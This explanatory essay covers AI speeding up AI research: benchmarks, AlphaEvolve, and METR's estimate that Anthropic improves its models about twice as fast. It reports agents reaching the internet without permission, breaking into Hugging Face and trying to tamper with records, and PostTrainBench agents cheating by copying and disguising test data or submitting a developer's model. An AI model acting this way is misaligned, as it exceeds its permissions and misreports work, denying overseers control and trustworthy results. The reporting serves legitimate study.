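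An acceleration that depended on new factories would be hard to miss and slow enough for people to respond, but one that ran on existing chips could go far inside a single company before outsiders noticed. In practice the loops would overlap. Forethought points out that companies would keep buying chips during a software explosion, so estimates that assume fixed hardware probably understate how fast AI could improve.

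### One program, a laboratory or a set of services

People who agree that AI will speed up AI research may picture very different systems doing that research. In the oldest picture, a single program rewrites itself, and each new version is better at writing the next. The program has its own goals and acts in the world. It also has most of the ability to improve AI, so people have few opportunities to inspect or redirect the process.

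Aschenbrenner describes something closer to an ordinary laboratory with a very large staff. He expected a leading company to go from a few hundred researchers to the equivalent of about 100 million, perhaps as early as 2027. The AI researchers would work on the next model as human researchers do, without needing to rewrite themselves or discover a new kind of progress. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms already make AI about three times more efficient each year. Ten years at that rate would make AI roughly 100,000 times more efficient, and he thinks the AI researchers could achieve that in one year.

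Drexler goes further and describes AI development without researchers. The work consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training methods, building tests and searching for better network designs, and none of them requires general intelligence. He expects companies to automate these tasks one at a time with specialised services. Progress could become very fast because the services would help build better services, but no single system would be improving itself. He calls AI agents "useful products, not necessary components" of this process.

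Drexler doubts the self-rewriting program because anyone building it would first need AI that was very good at developing AI. They could use that AI immediately in their normal research, where they could test each part separately and have independent systems check one another's work. Building it into a single opaque agent would be harder and would gain them nothing. Drexler accepts that the same AI would make dangerous agents easier to build for anyone who wanted one.

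AI research in 2026 uses workers like those Aschenbrenner described, in an organisation closer to Drexler's, and looks nothing like the self-rewriting program. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers often run several agents at once, and those agents start others to help them. The agents are general-purpose systems that write code, monitor training runs and fix faults, unlike the narrow specialists Drexler had in mind. People still decide what is worth doing, and high-level planning makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents produce. But Anthropic reports that its own staff no longer need to supply the method.

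The scale is still far below Aschenbrenner's. If OpenAI had 2,000 research staff, 3.1 agent-days for each of them would come to 6,200 a day, less than one three-thousandth of the 20 million researchers in the estimate by Chan and colleagues. The chips to run many more agents exist, but agents cannot yet do a full day of research well without a person directing them.

The shift from narrow services to general agents weakens the reassuring part of Drexler's argument. He expected developers to optimise each component so tightly for its task that it would have no capacity left for anything else. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had gone beyond their assigned tasks. It had assigned roughly 1,200 of them to cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the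 internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, all without needing to rewrite themselves.

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Its staff would then be supervising work they once did themselves, which would bring the lab closer to what Aschenbrenner describes.

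## What must AI be able to do first?

The automated researcher that OpenAI wants by 2028 would need to do the whole job of an AI researcher, including the parts that nobody knows how to test well. It would not need to be good at everything, or even at every part of computer science, because only some problems in computer science affect how fast AI improves.

### Which problems speed up AI

A computer science problem has high leverage on AI progress if solving it makes AI systems cheaper to train or run, or more capable for the same cost. One example is speeding up kernels, the small, low-level programs that carry out basic operations on a chip, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. Training a frontier model repeats a few such operations an enormous number of times, so a slightly faster kernel saves a lot of computing.

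Improving training algorithms has a large effect too, because they determine how much a model learns from each example. So does improving the network's architecture, or design, as the transformer showed. Models also practise in training environments, which are tasks with automatic checks, and these matter more as companies rely less on internet text. At the workshop Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company said he had used AI to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have made himself. Better chip designs help as well, but more slowly.

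The difficulty of a problem is a poor guide to how much solving it would speed up AI development. Shortening a training run by 1% may take a few days of dull work, while a mathematician can spend a career on a theorem that has no effect on training.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that has worked on several of these high-leverage problems. It improves a program by trial and error:

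1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini language models propose edits. A fast model produces many ideas, and a stronger one occasionally produces a better idea.
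4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, scores it, adds it to the database and returns to step 2.

Google used this method on its own computing systems, with these results:

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Measured result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| A matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
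| A kernel for attention, the central operation in a transformer | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed some unnecessary bits |

A 0.7% saving is worth having at Google's scale. In a fleet of a million machines, it would free up the equivalent of 7,000. The circuit improvement was less impressive, because software used later in Google's design process found it independently.

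The kernel result also shows why a large improvement in one component may improve the whole system only slightly. If a 23% speed-up saved only 1% of the training time, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much. It would take about seventy successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineering time at weeks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people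 months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and found a faster way to train Gemini, which is a small case of AI speeding up its own development. Because AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger language model, these gains could lead to further gains, as in an intelligence explosion. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of improvement takes months. The system also works only on problems where a computer can score the answers.

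### Famous proofs and faster training

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement on this problem in 56 years. The saving in Gemini's training time came from a lesser-known discovery, a rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip.

Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to get results in theoretical computer science that don't help train models faster. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it helped establish new results about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

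AI went much further in the same field in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method can do it. It is one of the field's great results, but it mostly establishes what computers cannot do efficiently.

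In November, OpenAI released an AI solution to a famous problem in linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under many simple limits, as when an airline assigns planes to routes. Sophie Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the solution is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The algorithm has no direct effect on training either, because companies train neural networks by adjusting the weights in many small steps, not by solving a linear program.

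The proofs could still matter indirectly, because a system that can find a completely new mathematical construction may also find new training methods. But a proof is unusually easy to check, and an AI system can fail at many proofs without wasting a three-month training run. The results are strong evidence that AI can solve very hard problems when they are precisely stated, but AI researchers spend much of their time on less well-defined problems.

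### The abilities an AI researcher needs

Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI research as a ladder, with software engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They list several general abilities that AI would probably need to climb it, such as finishing very long tasks and picking up new skills along the way. Put together, an automated researcher would have to:

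- write code;
- run experiments and debug them;
- work for days or longer without losing the thread;
- judge its own results;
- choose what to try next;
- set goals.

Progress on the lower rungs is much easier to measure. When Toner and colleagues published their report in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks (standard tests for AI) for the top two.

### Writing code

By about 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2025, some well-informed people had thought it was nowhere near writing software unsupervised. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a start-up that makes training data for automating software engineering, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that models were very far from doing even fairly simple engineering tasks by themselves, and that automating AI research would be vastly harder.

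Code can work and still not be what people want. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on its solution. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Chan and colleagues cite, found that projects would not accept many of the proposed changes (PRs) that pass these tests.

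This matters for AI research because its code stays in use for a long time. Suppose an agent adds a feature to a company's training software by copying 300 lines from another file and changing two of them. The feature passes every test. Six months later, someone fixes a fault in the original lines but doesn't know about the copy, so the fault remains there. A human engineer would probably have rejected the change because of the duplicated code, which a test suite can't detect.

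### Running and debugging experiments

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare AI agents with human experts at AI research. It set seven open-ended tasks, such as making a kernel faster or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts narrowly beat the agents with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

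The benchmark's tasks were self-contained and easy to score, and they did not involve the large codebases that researchers work with every day. Charles Foster of METR, which built the benchmark, told Transformer that there was a big gap between what it measured and what automating AI research would require. The results are also now two years old.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger part of the job by asking AI agents to carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, a target such as competition math or medical advice, internet access, one H100 chip and ten hours, but no starting code or training data. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven targets made 28 tasks.

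The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of these models averaged 51.1%. The agent's improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because models without post-training often lose marks by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raises the average to 18.1%.

AI agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a single target. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling other software with correctly formatted commands, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google wanted the model to be good at many things, while the agent only had to improve its score on one test. The result is still useful evidence because research teams often want to improve one measurable skill.

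Scores were rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored about six months later. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that improved results by structuring the agents' work, for instance into explicit stages for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation.

One attempt shows what the agents could and could not do. Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short programs. It found a suitable set of training data, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test questions, and started training on about 200,000 examples. After nearly six hours, training hit a time limit at 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, traced an error to a missing file, and raised the score from 0% to 37.3%. It debugged competently, but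 a careful researcher would have timed the first few minutes of training and worked out that the full run could not finish in time.

Some of the most realistic evidence AI companies have comes from debugging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from 41 real faults in the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 32 of them (78%). OpenAI considers debugging a key skill because a fault can waste a great deal of computing and delay the test of an idea. Astra scored below the level OpenAI set as indicative of what it calls "High" capability at AI self-improvement.

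The nine failures may matter more than one would expect from their number, because a company whose agent fixes four faults out of five still needs people who can fix the fifth. Those people will get the hardest cases with less practice on the easy ones. In another test, Astra did better than its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on one chip. OpenAI warns that this does not show that Astra can design and operate a frontier training run, where a mistake is far more expensive.

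### Working for days without losing the thread

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a four-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert four hours, although the model itself might need only twenty minutes.

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. In January 2026 it published a new estimate with longer tasks. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates from this estimate that time horizons for recent models double about every three and a half months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able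 to do months-long projects by mid-2028.

That extrapolation is uncertain, partly because the tasks are mostly coding, which companies have worked especially hard to improve. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to companies rapidly expanding training on problems with checkable answers. Companies cannot keep multiplying the share of their computing used for this training for many more years, so the essay predicts a slower trend in 2026 or 2027. A commenter on the essay also noted that if success means completing a task 80% of the time, progress appears to have returned to roughly its older pace.

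Completing tasks half the time is a low standard for long projects. If a project requires ten tasks in a row to succeed, an AI system that completes each task half the time would finish the project about once in a thousand attempts. A system that completes each task 80% of the time would finish about once in nine. Either system would finish far more often if it noticed its mistakes and tried again.

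Long work also requires memory. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, which is called its context window. When the window fills, the system has traditionally replaced older text with a summary, which may leave out something important. Rank and colleagues, for example, forbade agents to use an OpenAI model to generate training data. After two and a half hours, one agent noted the rule and changed its plan. After seven hours and several failed training runs, it used the OpenAI model anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context.

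OpenAI introduced a new way to preserve and retrieve earlier material in long coding sessions with GPT-6 Astra. That should prevent some failures of this kind. Agents can also quit early. In *PostTrainBench*, many stopped well before their ten hours were over, some after two or three. When Rank and colleagues gave them twenty hours, they often stopped before the tenth.

### Judging one's own results

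AlphaEvolve doesn't have to judge its own results, because a person wrote the evaluation function. Researchers have no such function for most questions. If a new training method raises a score by two points, somebody has to decide whether the method works, the result is luck, or the test questions leaked into the training data.

Toner and colleagues describe how companies already use language models to make judgements, such as filtering training data and grading answers, at a scale that would be impossible for people. OpenAI's debugging evaluation includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments without being told what to look for. A good researcher does similar work when checking a result that looks too good.

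But AI agents' results can also look better than they should. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit agents' work and found 23 cases of contamination in one group of runs, in which agents had used test questions or material built from them. Twelve of these cases came from Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one, it copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Another model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train its base model and submitted the developer's finished version instead.

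Rank and colleagues see a pattern in which more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations. Their results only weakly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second with 21.6% and had no violations.

An agent that cheats may be able to tell that its result is worthless. For a company that wants to automate research, cheating is at least as bad as poor judgement. Suppose 1,000 agents each test an idea and 50 of the ideas work. If one in ten of the other agents falsely reports a success, the company gets about 95 false successes alongside the 50 real ones, and has to use staff time or computing to tell them apart.

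### Choosing what to try

AI can now come up with research ideas, the part of research that used to look most clearly reserved for people. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in Nature in March, describes a system that automatically generates ideas, writes the code to test them, runs the experiments, analyses the results and writes a paper. Its developers submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and reviewers scored one highly enough for it to pass.

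The system shows that AI can carry out every step in the sequence at least once, but not that it can do good research reliably. Workshops have a lower standard than the main conference, and reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to discuss. Meeting that standard is easier than finding an idea that improves a frontier model. Chan and colleagues call the work an early proof of concept.

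They also cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. This could be very valuable even if people came up with the ideas. A laboratory with 100 plausible ideas and enough chips to test ten would make faster progress if AI picked a better ten than its researchers would.

The agents in *PostTrainBench* could choose any training method, but they all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed, and they added it only as a second stage. The agents put most of their effort into adjusting the data and settings.

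Agents may choose supervised fine-tuning because they fail to think of alternatives, or because it is simple and dependable and ten hours on one chip leaves little room to try riskier methods. Rank and colleagues think that matching the developers' versions will probably require something more ambitious, perhaps a new method.

### Setting goals

In a diagram of AlphaEvolve by Novikov and colleagues, a person defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?" *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that defining the "What?" took many months, as the experts worked out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They often discovered what they wanted only after seeing unsatisfactory results.

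An AI researcher would face the same difficulty. Suppose a company asks its agents to make a model better at science. The agents could improve its score on exam questions, its ability to criticise an experiment, or its usefulness to a chemist over six months. These goals call for different training data, and the goal that is easiest to measure is probably the least useful. Toner and colleagues call tasks like this "messy" because the instructions are vague, the context is large and success is hard to measure. Benchmarks contain few messy tasks because such tasks are hard to grade.

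There is little public evidence that AI can set good research goals. It may not need to set the broadest ones, since a company's leaders can choose to pursue cheaper training or a better scientific assistant. But someone has to turn such a goal into hundreds of specific projects and abandon the unpromising ones. If AI could do everything else, the people doing this work would limit how fast the laboratory could do research.

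### Will research judgement come with more training?

People in the field often use "research taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems and recognise promising results. They disagree about whether AI will acquire this ability through more of the training that taught it to code, or whether a new idea is needed.

Recent progress in software engineering suggests that more training could also improve AI's research skills. In 2025, Erdil thought unsupervised software engineering was far away, but companies then made rapid progress, largely by giving models more problems whose solutions could be checked. They can do something similar for research. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes a system that produces many post-training tasks and collects agents' attempts at them, so that a model can learn to do post-training directly. Chan and colleagues point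 out that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and see which ones help. An agent that makes thousands of such attempts might develop good research taste much as a person does, but with more practice.

The argument that AI needs a new idea starts from how people learn to do research. A doctoral student spends years on a few projects and gets better during each one. Toner and colleagues explain that today's models can use their training data or the information they are given, but don't keep building skills as they work. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning. Without it, a model has more notes on the hundredth day of a project than on the first, but is no more skilled.

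Feedback is also scarce for the most important choices. If it takes six months to find out whether a research direction works, a laboratory that follows 20 directions at a time gets only 40 results a year, and many of those will depend on luck. Current training methods need far more examples than that, although a person can learn something useful from 40 results.

Both problems have workarounds. A company could regularly retrain its models on records of their recent work, which would give them a slow form of learning on the job. It could also train them on past AI research, where the results are already known. For example, a model could read a proposal from 2023 and predict what happened. But researchers publish their successes more often than their failures, so a model trained on papers might become too optimistic.

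If judgement about small, quick experiments carries over to large, slow ones, companies can produce all the practice that models need. Otherwise, models may become excellent at finding improvements that work on one chip in an afternoon but disappear in a frontier training run. The transformer helps much more at large scale than at small scale, which is a reason to expect that judgement won't carry over completely.

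Evidence may not settle the dispute in advance. Toner and colleagues found that people on both sides could explain away results that seemed to count against them. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, some participants saw a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools and expected a quick fix. Likewise, when AI automates another part of research, one side sees progress towards full automation and the other sees AI finishing the easy parts. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how long AI takes to move from each rung of the ladder to the next.

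AI systems have improved quickly so far, which supports the view that ordinary training will produce a good deal of research judgement. They already predict the results of some experiments better than experts do, without continual learning. There is much less evidence that ordinary training will produce good judgement about choices whose results take months to appear, and more training on short tasks may not help with those.

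### The milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, divides the path from AI coding to superintelligence into four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI system can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work of AI research |
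| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best human researchers |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task at a level far above the best human at it |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and the other milestones follow over the next several months. By early December 2026, no publicly known system had reached any of them. The superhuman coder is the closest, since AI quickly and cheaply writes most of the code at the leading companies. But the definition covers any coding task, and in September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra failed nine debugging problems that OpenAI researchers had solved. A company could also have a stronger system that it has not publicly described.

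The second milestone could come long after the first. A superhuman coder could almost immediately build any experiment a researcher asked for, yet not know which experiments to run. *AI 2027* expects AI to reach the second milestone within months of the first, partly because superhuman coders would speed up the research needed to get there. Someone who thinks that giving AI research judgement will require a new idea could accept the scenario's date for the first milestone and still expect the second to take many more years.

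## How much faster is AI research already?

AI can speed up AI research well before it reaches any of the milestones in *AI 2027*. In the most thorough outside attempt to measure this, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The estimate is rough, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence behind it.

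Claims about the speed-up can differ a lot because people measure different things. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. The pace of AI progress is how quickly a company's models get better. Labour uplift is normally much larger than the resulting speed-up in progress, because improving models also takes chips, and faster researchers don't make the chips run faster. Anthropic's staff could therefore work ten times as fast while its models improved only twice as fast.

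### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it didn't ask to try them.

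Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade, so it leaves out much of the messy work in AI research.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

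The redactions matter because Anthropic's public statements had been less informative than its private ones. In its public risk report that August, the company called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed it. In its review of the report's "Risks from automated R&D" section, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

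METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have given outsiders some direct evidence of safety research's share. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR was not fully independent of Anthropic. One team member had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. But both facts would give METR more reason to be lenient with Anthropic than to exaggerate the speed-up, unless Anthropic wanted its research to look fast.

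### What rose 1.9 times as fast

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one trend to the scores up to October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The second trend rises about 1.9 times as fast as the first.

| METR's calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
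|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include or how to build the index. How the index is built matters because capability has no natural unit. There is no direct way to tell whether a model improves as much when it learns to fix simple bugs as when it later learns to fix hard ones, so METR had to assume how difficult the tasks are relative to one another. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

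METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Evidence from unreleased models makes a lasting speed-up more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could also be explained by Anthropic making one big jump with Claude Mythos and then continuing at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation well, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

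Benchmarks are becoming a worse guide as models improve. METR says that the ones Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score near the top. A saturated benchmark can't show whether a new model improved a little or a lot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

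On the public evidence, Anthropic's pace has probably increased, but the index alone gives little reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4. METR's judgement of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence, so accepting it means trusting METR.

### How much of the increase comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It considers this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

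The simplest alternative explanation for the speed-up would be bigger training runs, but METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. Another is hiring, which one Anthropic researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor. A third possibility is a change in training methods that would have helped even if people had written all the code.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments by a pseudonymous writer, develops that last possibility. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models went through a very similar change, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was just late to benefit from the same kind of training.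 If AI-assisted research had caused a further acceleration, one might expect the industry's leading models to be improving at four times the original rate by now, and they aren't.

The objection is hard to dismiss using public data. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so METR may have a good answer that it can't publish. Time should help settle the matter, because a new training method would raise the pace only once, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should raise it again.

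AI was still mostly helping people do research rather than doing it alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### Cotra's estimate of labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument has four steps:

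1. **Overall progress has doubled because of AI.** Cotra measures progress in effective compute, so this assumes that a doubled slope on the index means effective compute is growing at twice its old rate.
2. **Software progress must then be two to three times as fast.** This assumes that training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all of the extra growth.
3. **Labour uplift must be four to nine times.** This assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter about equally, and that experiment compute hasn't grown faster than usual.
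4. **Today's uplift must be higher still, perhaps ten times.** This assumes that the easy ideas run out sooner when researchers find them faster.

To illustrate the second step, suppose chips and software each used to multiply effective compute by 4 every year, for a total of 16. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, multiplying effective compute by 16 × 16 = 256. Chips still supply a factor of 4, so software has to supply 64, which is three years of software progress at the old rate (4 × 4 × 4). If software had instead been contributing twice as much as chips, it would only need to progress 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

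The third step uses a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

pace of software progress = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

With the same experiment compute, doubling the pace of research takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Labour has to grow faster than the pace because researchers have to test their ideas. If they come up with ideas nine times as fast but have no more chips to test them on, they will have to wait to test many of them.

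The fourth step is about keeping up the new pace. Before AI helped much, a company offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. At the faster pace, it uses up ideas sooner but doesn't hire any faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to stop progress from slowing again. Cotra calls the resulting figure of ten very uncertain.

Cotra uses a tenfold uplift to mean that each researcher gets as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten, not that each researcher has become a team of ten. If this is right, it is much more dramatic than "twice as fast" sounds, and it matters for forecasts of what happens next.

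The trouble is that squaring a number also magnifies any error in it. Here is what the same formulas give for other overall speeds, if chips and software used to contribute equally and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find:

| Overall pace | Software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
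| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR wouldn't have been surprised by either the first or the last of these speeds, so the method supports the claim that researchers are working several times as fast about as well as it supports the claim that they are working ten times as fast. Even the lowest figure assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up.

Cotra finds some support in informal staff reports of a twelvefold uplift. The reports came from Slack polls that people answered by choosing an emoji, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

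### Tadepalli's objection about research compute

Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more compute too. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training runs, but not in the compute used for experiments, which accounts for most of a company's research spending.

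Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which is close to Cotra's:

software progress = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive and Anthropic triples their compute to match. The extra labour alone would make software progress 1.8 times as fast, and the extra compute multiplies that by 1.6, for a total of 3. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, so Tadepalli divides that 80% in the same proportions. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes.

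Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" now that code was no longer a problem. Another said that people could try ten ideas and see which ones worked. All ten need chips to run on. Anthropic could also afford more of them, as its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

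The objection depends on how cheaply Anthropic can get the extra compute. Chips are scarce, and any used for experiments can't train the next model or serve customers. If each further doubling of research compute costs much more than the last, a sensible company will add less of it, and AI's share of the credit rises. In Tadepalli's basic model, that share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about two and a half times with every doubling. The company might also have been slow to reallocate its compute, but Tadepalli doubts this because a frontier company thinks about allocation all the time.

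Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. Suppose a farmer buys a tractor and then rents twice as much land because the tractor can plough it. The whole extra harvest is due to the tractor in the sense that the tractor is why the farmer expanded, but the extra crops also needed the extra land. METR may have counted the extra experiments as an effect of AI, in which case 80% and 44% could both be right. The difference still matters, because if every gain in labour needs a matching gain in compute, the company can't speed up much on the chips it already has.

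Tadepalli's argument could also lower Cotra's estimate. Cotra squares the software speed-up because experiment compute is growing only as fast as usual. If compute rises in step with labour, the squaring no longer applies, and tripling researchers' productivity is enough to triple software progress. The uplift would then be two to three times instead of four to nine. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which range is closer to the truth, since the company has not published how much its research compute grew.

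### What the code figures measure

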